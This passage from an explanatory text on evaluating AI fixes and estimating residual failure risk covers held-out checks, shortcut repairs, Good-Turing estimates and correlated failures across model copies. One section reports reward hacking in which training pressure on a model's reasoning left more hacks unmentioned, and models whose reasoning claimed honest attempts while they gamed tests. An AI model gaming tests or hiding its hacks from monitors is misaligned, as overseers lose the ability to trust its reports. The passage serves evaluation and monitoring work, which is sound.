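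| 20 failures the developers saw | 1 | 20 | 18 |
| 20 held-out failures | 1 | 3 | 17 |
| 100 fresh questions about loans | 60 | 62 | 94 |
| 500 old successes | 495 | 494 | 483 |

Pasting in the answers fixed almost nothing beyond the failures the developers saw, as the other rows show. It looks like the better repair if you consider those failures alone.

The last row shows how the training affected the old successes. On a plain rerun, five of the 500 fail by chance, but after the training 17 do, so the training probably broke about 12, or 2.4 percent. If the full test has 960 successes, that rate means about 23 new failures. The training removed 33 more of the original 40 failures than a plain rerun did, so the net gain is only about ten successes.

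If the developer revises the fix after seeing how it performs on held-out failures, the next check needs new failures, because the old ones have influenced the fix. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives an upper limit on the error of a repaired classifier. The limit holds only if the check uses data that played no part in finding the shortcuts.

Regression checks can also catch an old failure if it returns. After Claude produced stray Thai greetings, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such a test would catch the same symptom from any cause, but would miss the same server fault if it produced a different symptom.

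### Counting causes by patches

Programmers have long used fixes to count causes. If two inputs crash a program and one small patch stops both crashes, they attribute both to the same bug. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) used this method to check how well automatic tools group crashes. The crashes came from fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and records the ones that crash it.

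Researchers had 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version of cxxfilt, a small utility for programmers. Developers had been repairing cxxfilt for years since then, so the researchers built 812 later versions, ran every input on each one, and noted which change stopped each crash. Nine bug fixes stopped the crashes for all but 102 of the inputs. Of those 102, 98 still crashed the current version, and four stopped causing crashes after changes with no obvious connection to the crash.

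The researchers then compared this count with two common ways of grouping crashes automatically. A *coverage profile* records which parts of the program ran on an input. A *stack hash* summarises the functions active when the program crashed, in this case the top three.

| Method | Groups | Groups per bug |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage profile | 57,044 | about 6,340 |
| Stack hash | 595 | 66 |
| Patches | 9 | 1 |

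Grouping crashes by stack hash split one bug into 362 groups. It also combined different bugs, since about 16 percent of the hashes came from more than one bug. One bug had crashed the program on only two inputs, and both crashes shared their hashes with crashes from other bugs, so someone who kept one crash per hash could have missed that bug entirely. Three of the nine bugs caused 98 percent of the crashes that the fixes stopped, so even a long list of failures can contain little evidence about the rarer causes.

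Counting bugs by their patches is accurate only if each patch fixes exactly one bug. A change to a program can stop a crash by accident while the memory error behind it remains, so Klees and colleagues added checks that report such errors even when nothing crashes. They also read every change that stopped a crash to see whether it fixed more than one bug. One change had imported a batch of repairs from another copy of the code, and they split it into five, which raised their count from five bugs to nine. *FuzzerAid*, a later tool for grouping crashes, also relies on the assumption that a crash belongs to the bug whose patch stops it, and its 2022 paper labels crashes that match no known bug "unknown".

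This method also works well for the software around a model. A corrected grading rule or a repaired search tool is a local change, and the evaluator can count the failures that disappear with it. A length check in a program affects only inputs that are too long, but retraining a model on loan periods changes weights that it uses for every answer. Some failures may disappear because the model was close to the right answer and almost any change to its weights would have corrected them.

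An evaluator can still count causes by applying each repair to a separate copy of the original model and comparing the results. Suppose one repair removes 30 of 60 failures, another removes 28, and both remove 26 of the same failures. If the repairs were independent, the expected overlap would be 14. The repairs therefore probably act on the same cause, and the evaluator should count it once. As a control, a third copy gets the same amount of training on irrelevant facts. If that training also removes most of the 26 shared failures, the overlap reflects fragile failures rather than a shared cause.

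### A fix that covers only the tested examples

The pasted answers are an extreme case of a repair that fixes only the examples used to make it. Training on a few dozen corrected answers can have a similar effect, because the model may learn those answers, or that style of question, and still apply the faulty rule elsewhere. The sign of this is that the model does much better on the failures the developer saw than on held-out ones.

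The remaining wrong answers can show whether the model still uses the old rule. Suppose a developer trains the model that counts 100 minutes in an hour on corrected questions about ferries, roasts and piano lessons. If it now gets those right but still answers 2 hours 15 minutes for a shift from 7:40 to 9:15, it is still using the old rule. The evaluator should test new settings, wordings and numbers, because changing only the numbers would test for only part of what the model might have memorised.

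### A fix that hides the symptom

A fix may change the evidence of a failure without correcting the failure. Google gave an example in October 2026 from a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The failure was *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives results from a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 percent. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would therefore have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

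If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the reasoning visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison supports Google's conclusion that pressure on the reasoning caused more hacks to go unmentioned.

Other kinds of training pressure can also make a model's reasoning misleading. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models trained with a KL penalty, which discourages them from drifting far from their original behaviour. These models still learned to hack, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

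A repair may only be hiding a failure if the measure it acts on improves while another measure of the same failure does not. An evaluator should therefore score the final result in a way that the repair can't influence, for example by inspecting the submitted code for edits to the tests. The evaluator can also withdraw the repair and see whether the failure returns. When employees noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins, OpenAI added an instruction to its programming agent Codex to suppress them, and published a command that starts Codex without the instruction. If the goblins return when someone runs the command, the instruction was only hiding the habit. OpenAI's other repairs, removing the reward that favoured goblins and filtering creature words out of the training data, acted on the cause, but GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

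### A fix that strengthens another shortcut

A model that loses one shortcut may make more errors because of another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) showed this with UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures. The model had to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95 percent of the cars had a matching background, and 95 percent had a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant for a city car or a cow for a country car.

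The researchers compared ordinary training with a method that gives extra weight to the groups of pictures on which the model does worst. The method needs labels for the background, the object or both to form these groups. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when a feature did not match the car.

| Labels used in the repair | Only background misleading | Only object misleading | Both misleading |
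|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Repairing one shortcut more than doubled the accuracy lost to the other. With another repair method that used only the object labels, the loss from misleading backgrounds reached 60.2 points. This damage is easy to miss because every repair in the table helped when both features were misleading, and the background repair lowered accuracy only from 97.6 to 96.0 percent on pictures like those in training.

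The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many photographs of cartons in ImageNet, a standard image collection, had a watermark, and that models used it to recognise cartons. Adding a watermark to the test images raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points for an ordinary model and by 36 points for a model trained to rely less on texture. But ImageNet has only 50 test images of cartons, so the six-point difference between the models amounts to three images.

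Alavi explains the effect with a simple model in which each feature casts a weighted vote:

total = real feature + helpful shortcuts − misleading shortcuts

Suppose the car has a weight of 2, the background 4 and the object 3. The classifier is right if the total is above zero.

| Picture | Before the repair | Background removed | Both shortcuts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only object misleading | 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 |
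| Only background misleading | 2 − 4 + 3 = 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| Both misleading | 2 − 4 − 3 = −5 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 |

Removing the background makes the classifier wrong on pictures where only the object is misleading, because the background had outweighed the object. The object's weight is still 3, so on this account the second shortcut can cause new errors without growing stronger. The worst total still improves, from −5 to −1, so a partial repair can be worth making even though it harms some groups.

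Alavi tested this on photographs of cats and dogs with four artificial clues, such as a coloured border. Removing one clue lowered accuracy by an average of 32.7 points on groups where that clue had been helpful and a remaining one was misleading. With eight clues, removing four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on groups where only some of the other four were misleading. The effect was much smaller in composite photographs of birds. Removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3 to 93.5 percent and raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5 to 93.4 percent.

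To catch this problem, the evaluator needs a separate set of items for each known shortcut, in which only that shortcut points to the wrong answer, and should compare the results on each set before and after the repair. Suppose a model favours the longest option in multiple-choice questions and also the option that repeats words from the question. After a repair for length, the evaluator should test the model on questions in which the longest option is correct and a shorter one repeats words from the question. More errors on these questions than before the repair would reveal the second shortcut.

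Changing one shortcut at a time can miss shortcuts. With eight clues in the pictures, changing one rarely altered the classifier's answer, because the other seven still supported the original answer. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured changes in the classifier's confidence found all eight. The confidence test also needs a placebo edit for comparison. In another experiment, Alavi's method wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as swapping one background for another of the same type, when it compared them only with trivial pixel changes. It confirmed none when it compared them with a placebo.

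None of these tests covers a shortcut that nobody has thought of. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that the usual evaluations confirm only that a model avoids specific known shortcuts. Fresh items from new sources are the best protection, because a shortcut that worked in the old data may not work there.

### A fix that uncovers an older fault

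Fixing a problem and removing its old workaround can expose another fault, as when Anthropic's repair of its token selection exposed the compiler bug. When this happens, a new kind of failure appears or a very old one returns right after the change, which is easy to mistake for a failed repair.

Suppose the library assistant sends every due date through a calendar tool, which a developer added long ago because the dates were sometimes wrong. A new developer corrects the false belief about loan periods and removes the tool, thinking it is no longer necessary. With the tool still on, the correction would have cut failures on 200 questions from 40 to 6. Removing the tool adds 24 failures, because the model counts every month as 30 days. The total therefore falls only to 30, which makes the correction seem to have mostly failed.

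Making the two changes separately and testing after each one shows the effect of each. The evaluator should also rerun the failures that led to the workaround, which is a reason to keep them on file for as long as the workaround exists.

### How a fix should change belief in one cause

A repair can fail even if the failures share a cause, and it can succeed even if they don't. How strongly the result favors one explanation depends on how likely that result would be under each. Suppose an evaluator thinks the library assistant's failures are equally likely to have separate causes or to share one, the loan period. The percentages below are invented.

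| Result on held-out failures | Chance if one cause | Chance if separate causes | Belief in one cause afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most disappear, unrelated failures remain | 57% | 2% | 97% |
| Most disappear, and so do unrelated failures | 15% | 15% | 50% |
| Most remain, though the model now knows the loan period | 3% | 58% | 5% |
| Most remain, and the model still has the period wrong | 25% | 25% | 50% |

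The last column is the chance under one cause divided by the sum of the two chances. In two of the four rows, the evaluator has learned nothing about the number of causes, because the repair was either too broad or had no effect. To tell the rows apart, the evaluator has to rerun unrelated failures and ask the model directly how long loans last. Success on the failures that the developer saw should hardly change the evaluator's belief, since pasting in the answers would produce the same result.

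If about half of the held-out failures disappear, the group probably had more than one cause. The evaluator should split the group, credit the repair with the failures it removed, and look for another cause of the rest. New failures on the same topic some months later are weaker evidence against the original diagnosis, because they may have a different cause. The polling errors of 2020, for example, probably had a different cause, since most pollsters had begun weighting by education by then.

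## Estimating the risk that remains after fixes

Even a fix that passes every check removes only causes of failure that someone has found. The *residual risk* is the probability of failure per use that remains after the known causes are fixed. If the fixes work, all of this risk comes from causes that no test has revealed. Statisticians call the total probability of those causes the *missing mass*. An evaluator can estimate it without identifying those causes, by counting how many known causes turned up only once.

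### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose an evaluator makes n test runs and sorts the failures by cause. If s causes appear exactly once, the chance that the next run reveals a new cause is about s/n. To see why, imagine that any one of the n runs had come last. It would have revealed a new cause only if it failed and no other run failed for the same reason, which is true of s of the n runs. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

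Algebra gives the same answer. If cause i makes a run fail with probability pᵢ, all n runs miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The average missing mass after n runs is therefore

M(n) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Cause i appears exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n runs could be the one that meets it. Adding this up over all causes and dividing by n gives

average of s/n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ = M(n − 1)

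So s/n is exactly right on average for a test with one run fewer, a difference that matters only in tiny samples. *Forking* (2026) applies the identity to the words that follow a phrase in a model's training text and notes that the ratio is always 1 after a single observation.

The table applies the estimate to the 1,000 runs with 40 failures.

| Causes of the 40 failures | Causes seen once | Estimated risk after fixing every known cause |
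|---|---|---|
| 40 separate causes | 40 | 4% |
| One cause of 30 failures, ten causes of one each | 10 | 1% |
| One cause | 0 | 0% |

In the first row, the model fails about 4 percent of the time both before and after the repairs. For example, if it had 4,000 faults that each caused a failure once in 100,000 runs, fixing 40 of them would lower the failure rate from 4 percent to 3.96 percent. In the second row, a single repair accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

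The zero in the last row is only an estimate. A cause that affects an average of one in 1,000 runs has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 1,000 runs.

### How the grouping changes the estimate

The value of s depends on how the evaluator grouped the failures. Suppose two failures come from the outdated tax guide, one a wrong deadline and the other a wrong rate. If the evaluator treats each false fact as a separate cause, there are two causes seen once each, which add 0.2 points to the estimate. The failures add nothing if the evaluator treats the guide as the cause, because that cause was seen twice.

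Whether to count documents or facts depends on the repair. Documents are the right unit if the developer removes the guide, but not if a company corrects only the deadline and the rate. The guide's other errors then remain, so the right unit is facts.

The categories in published lists of failure types seldom correspond to individual repairs. Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish the categories that researchers name from the hidden causes behind them, which nobody can count directly. If an evaluator sorted 7,000 failures into 17 broad categories, every category would probably contain many failures. The estimate of remaining risk would then be zero, regardless of how much risk actually remained.

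In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) apply similar reasoning to conditions of use. They define blind-spot mass as the share of real use that falls under conditions with fewer than a chosen number of examples in the data. They studied wearable sensors that recognise activities such as walking. Dividing 14 activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement produced 78 conditions and raised the blind-spot mass. With a still finer division and a threshold of five examples, it reached about 95 percent.

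Pal and colleagues found about 95 percent again in records of 275 hospital admissions, sorted by diagnosis code, and present this as evidence that the measure works across fields. The match may only show that both datasets were divided very finely, since 275 admissions spread over many codes leave most codes with fewer than five admissions. They also calculated the figures from the observed share of each condition rather than from the Good-Turing formula, so the figures leave out conditions that never appeared in the data. The measure isn't a failure rate, because a model may handle a rare condition well, but it indicates where the evidence is thin, which is useful for choosing what to test next.

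### How far to trust the estimate

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, recommend s/n to developers deciding whether to release software. They argue that it errs on the safe side because it treats every cause seen once as a sign of unseen ones, even though some of those causes are ordinary and happened to appear only once. They tested it on simulated software with 20 bugs, each affecting 5 percent of users.

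| Users sampled | Average s/n | Average missing mass | Samples in which s/n was not too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.28% | 27.66% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.09% | 7.65% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

The estimate is slightly too high on average, which matches the algebra. But a developer has only one sample, and with 25 users the estimate was too low almost half the time.

In the last row, the estimate was too low in nearly every sample that had missed a bug. The 89 percent comes almost entirely from samples of 100 users in which all 20 bugs had already appeared, so nothing remained to underestimate. In the other samples, the missing mass was at least 5 percent. For s/n to reach 5 percent, five of the other bugs would each have had to appear exactly once, which almost never happens.

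David McAllester and Luis Ortiz proved limits on how far the missing mass can stray from its average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, used these limits to relate a model's false statements to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. In their version, with probability at least 1 − γ,

|s/n − missing mass| ≤ 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) ÷ n)

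For 1,000 runs and 95 percent confidence (γ = 0.05), the right-hand side is 0.16, or 16 percentage points. An estimate of 4 percent then guarantees only that the missing mass is below about 20 percent. The plain failure count gives a tighter bound. With 40 failures in 1,000 runs, the model's total failure rate is below about 5.4 percent, and the missing mass can't be larger than the total. Reducing the formula's margin to one percentage point would take about 257,000 runs.

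The guarantee is so loose because it holds for any possible set of causes. The usual error is much smaller. With ten causes each seen once, chance typically moves the count by about three, or 0.3 points.

### The worst case for a given number of faults

In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield started from the number of faults instead. They assumed that developers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure. Faults that often cause failures then disappear quickly, while very rare ones survive but do little harm, so the most troublesome faults are those in between.

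A fault that causes failures at rate λ remains after a period of use t with probability e^(−λt). Its average contribution to the later failure rate is therefore λe^(−λt). The table gives this for 1,000 runs.

| How often the fault strikes | Chance that it survives 1,000 runs | Average contribution afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 runs | 0.005% | 0.00005% |
| Once in 1,000 runs | 37% | 0.037% |
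| Once in 100,000 runs | 99% | 0.001% |

Setting the derivative of λe^(−λt) to zero gives λ = 1/t, so the worst fault is one that strikes about once during the test. Its contribution is 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718. For N faults,

average failure rate after t ≤ N ÷ (e × t)

Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, showed that the same limit holds when t is the number of separate test runs. With t = 1,000, the limit is 0.04 percent for one fault and 1.5 percent for 40.

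This limit applies to the average over many possible tests. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs adds 0.1 percent to the remaining risk if it is still there after the fixes, and nothing if it isn't. The 0.037 percent is the average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

N is the number of faults that existed at the start, including those that nobody has found. An evaluator who found 40 causes once each can't put 40 into the formula. The limit would be 1.5 percent, but the Good-Turing estimate is 4 percent, and the two can agree only if there were at least 109 causes. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, uses an ecologists' formula called Chao1 to estimate the total. From 40 kinds seen once and none seen twice, the usual small-sample version gives

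40 + (40 × 39) ÷ 2 = 820

With 820 faults, the worst-case failure rate is 30 percent, far above the rate the evaluator measured. The worst-case formula is therefore of little use when there are many faults, but much more useful when there is good reason to think only a few remain.

For some of their data, Bishop and Bloomfield assumed that N was 1.5 times the number of known faults. The limit can also be very cautious, because it is reached only if every fault has the worst possible rate. In field data from a telephone switch, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the predicted minimum.

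### Retesting after the fix

Fresh runs give more direct evidence. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so n runs without a failure put the rate below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons who had never had a particular complication and might conclude that it couldn't happen.

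After 1,000 runs with no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.3 percent. If correlation within templates reduces the effective sample size to 250, the limit rises to 1.2 percent. This adjustment overcorrects when there are no failures. A beta-binomial model with the same 20 templates and a correlation of 0.06 gives a limit of about 0.7 percent.

A limit of 0.3 percent still allows 3,000 failures a day in a service with a million daily runs. A small test provides even less evidence about rare harms. Kaur calculates that a model which produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 59 percent chance of passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a standard safety test. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would take about 3,000 prompts.

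Plain reruns become impractical for much rarer failures. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's weights to make a particular failure common, then correct the estimate for this change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain failing answer, each such answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain reruns.

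The estimates were still rough. For events rarer than one in ten million, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. The models were also small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters. More importantly, someone has to define a failure before the method can estimate its risk, so the method can't reveal an unknown cause.

The risk over many attempts also depends on whether a mistake erases earlier progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task. Suppose the agent tries each of four steps ten times and never succeeds. If every mistake sends it back to the beginning, we can be 97.5 percent confident that its chance of completing the task stays below 1 percent for at least 169 attempts at single steps. If it keeps its progress after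 a mistake, the same test results support that bound for only ten attempts.

### Combining the two explanations

An evaluator is rarely certain whether forty failures had one cause or forty. Suppose that after the checks on a fix, the evaluator has 70 percent belief in one cause and 30 percent in forty. With one cause, the risk left after the repair is close to zero, and the worst-case formula suggests allowing 0.04 percent for one other fault. With forty, it is about 4 percent. The expected risk is

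0.7 × 0.04% + 0.3 × 4% = 1.2%

The true failure rate is probably either far below the 1.2 percent average or more than three times as high, and new runs can quickly distinguish the two cases. If 4 percent of runs still fail, the chance of 200 clean runs is 0.96²⁰⁰, or about one in 3,500, compared with 92 percent if only 0.04 percent fail.

| Fresh runs, all clean | Belief in forty causes | Expected remaining risk |
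|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 200 | 0.01% | 0.04% |

The number of runs needed depends on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to needlessly delay a safe one. If it would be L times as bad, Kaur's rule is that the developer should release the model only when the odds that it is unsafe are below 1 to L. With L = 100, this takes 93 clean runs.

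The table assumes that the fresh questions are independent. If they come from a few templates, 200 runs may provide only as much evidence as 50 independent ones, which leaves a 5 percent probability of forty causes. The table also omits the intermediate case, in which one cause produced 30 of the failures and about 1 percent of runs still fail. Such a model would pass all 200 fresh runs 13 percent of the time, so the clean runs nearly rule out forty causes but not this case. The evaluator would need 299 clean runs to bring the chance of such a model passing them all below 5 percent.

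### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that people will use the model the way the evaluator tested it. Bishop gives the example of a program with a shared section and two branches, all of equal length. If testers send 99 percent of runs down one branch but users divide evenly between the two, the worst-case limit becomes 17 times as high, because users run the barely tested branch 50 times as often as testers did. If testers had used both branches equally, the limit would not have risen even if every user had chosen the same branch.

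Tests of AI models can differ greatly from real use. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The comparison doesn't measure how well the test prompts represent real attacks, which are rare in ordinary queries. But without some reason to think that the tests resemble real use, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

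The calculations also assume that every fix works and introduces no new faults. If each failure has a one in two chance of leading to a successful repair, Bishop and Bloomfield's limit doubles. If a repair introduces a new fault, the limit of 1/(e·t) applies to that fault only with t counted from the repair. A fix that merely hides a symptom is worse, because the failures continue but are no longer counted.

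A successful fix can also expose faults that no run could reach before. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that s/n already accounts for these, since no more users can reach the hidden fault than reach the one in front of it. That holds only while the fault in front is also unseen. Suppose 300 of 1,000 agent runs stop at a known login error. After the repair, all 300 may meet a second fault that s/n did not account for. The two researchers describe their estimate as a snapshot of the current software, so a developer needs fresh runs after a repair like this.

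If an evaluator wrongly merges causes, s is too low and the model looks safer than it is. Splitting one cause into several has the opposite effect. For example, one bad tool call might produce a wrong date, a wrong price and a missing file in the same run. Counting these as three causes, each seen once, would triple their contribution to the estimate. Software testers have a similar problem when they count newly reached pieces of code, because some pieces run only when others do. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) finds that the Good-Turing estimate is too high in such cases. The estimate is too low if the judge misses failures whose causes would have been new to the list.

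Finally, the formulas assume that nobody is searching for failures. A tester who finds one failure and then writes ten variations of it turns a cause seen once into one seen eleven times. The estimated risk falls, although the tester has learned nothing about other causes. A list that includes each bug only once has the opposite problem, because every bug then looks like a cause seen once, and s/n is 100 percent.

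Searchers also improve with practice. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) examines tools that use what they learn from earlier inputs to choose new ones. The chance that such a tool finds a particular error rises over time, so its early results understate what it will find later. The same is true of a person trying to get harmful answers from a model. Kaur therefore recommends counting a series of prompts as one trial if each builds on the last, even if there are a hundred of them.

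### Many copies failing at once

Residual risk is an average per use, so it doesn't show how many copies of a model will fail together. Suppose 1,000 clinics use copies of the same model to book appointments, and each copy fails on two days a year. If the failures are independent, five or six copies fail on a typical day, and 30 would practically never fail at once. But if the model can't handle the days when the clocks change, all 1,000 copies fail on the same two days and none fail on the others. The average is the same, but on those two days patients can't book at any of the clinics.

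For k copies that each fail with probability p, with a correlation of ρ between any two, the standard deviation of the share that fails is

√(p(1 − p) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k))

As with averaging polls, a larger k shrinks only the second term.

| Correlation between copies | Average number failing per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 0.06 | 5.5 | 18 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 74 |

Even a correlation of 0.06 makes the number of failures vary about eight times as much as it would if failures were independent. Testing one copy for a long time can't show which row applies. The evaluator has to run many copies under the same conditions, such as the same date or the same web page, and record which fail together.

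Correlation is most harmful where people rely on second chances. If a clinic uses three copies as backups for one another, independent failures would disable all three on about one day in six million, but the clock fault disables them all twice a year. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the same problem for people who apply to several firms that use one model. If each of five employers wrongly rejects 10 percent of good applicants, independent mistakes would lead all five to reject one good applicant in 100,000, while identical mistakes would lead them all to reject one in ten.

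A hidden condition can link the steps of a task in the same way. If an agent gets past each of two safeguards 1 percent of the time, and the outcomes are independent, it gets past both 0.01 percent of the time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that if one unobserved condition decides both outcomes, the chance is the full 1 percent. A wrongly set permission could be such a condition. Testing the two safeguards separately would not reveal the link.

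The strength of the correlation between real copies is less certain. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the correlation between agents built on one model near 1. At that correlation, a bank should prepare for the sum of all its agents' worst losses, with no discount for having many agents. This estimate is reasonable for a stable fault that every agent meets at the same time, but it is probably too pessimistic for ordinary mistakes, because copies receive different inputs and many failures appear in only some runs of the same input.

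Stable faults are more serious when many sectors rely on the same few models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in one widely used model can spread to healthcare, finance and education at the same time. Agreement between copies of a model does not protect against this. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that agents that all fail on the same input can look reliable because they agree.

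*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), written for insurers, gives two reasons why losses may be smaller than this suggests. AI companies offer several model families that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup model from another company ready. But models from different companies also share mistakes. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two strong models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. A backup also helps only if someone notices that the first model has failed. An outage is obvious, but a clinic may not discover an appointment booked for the wrong hour until the patient arrives.
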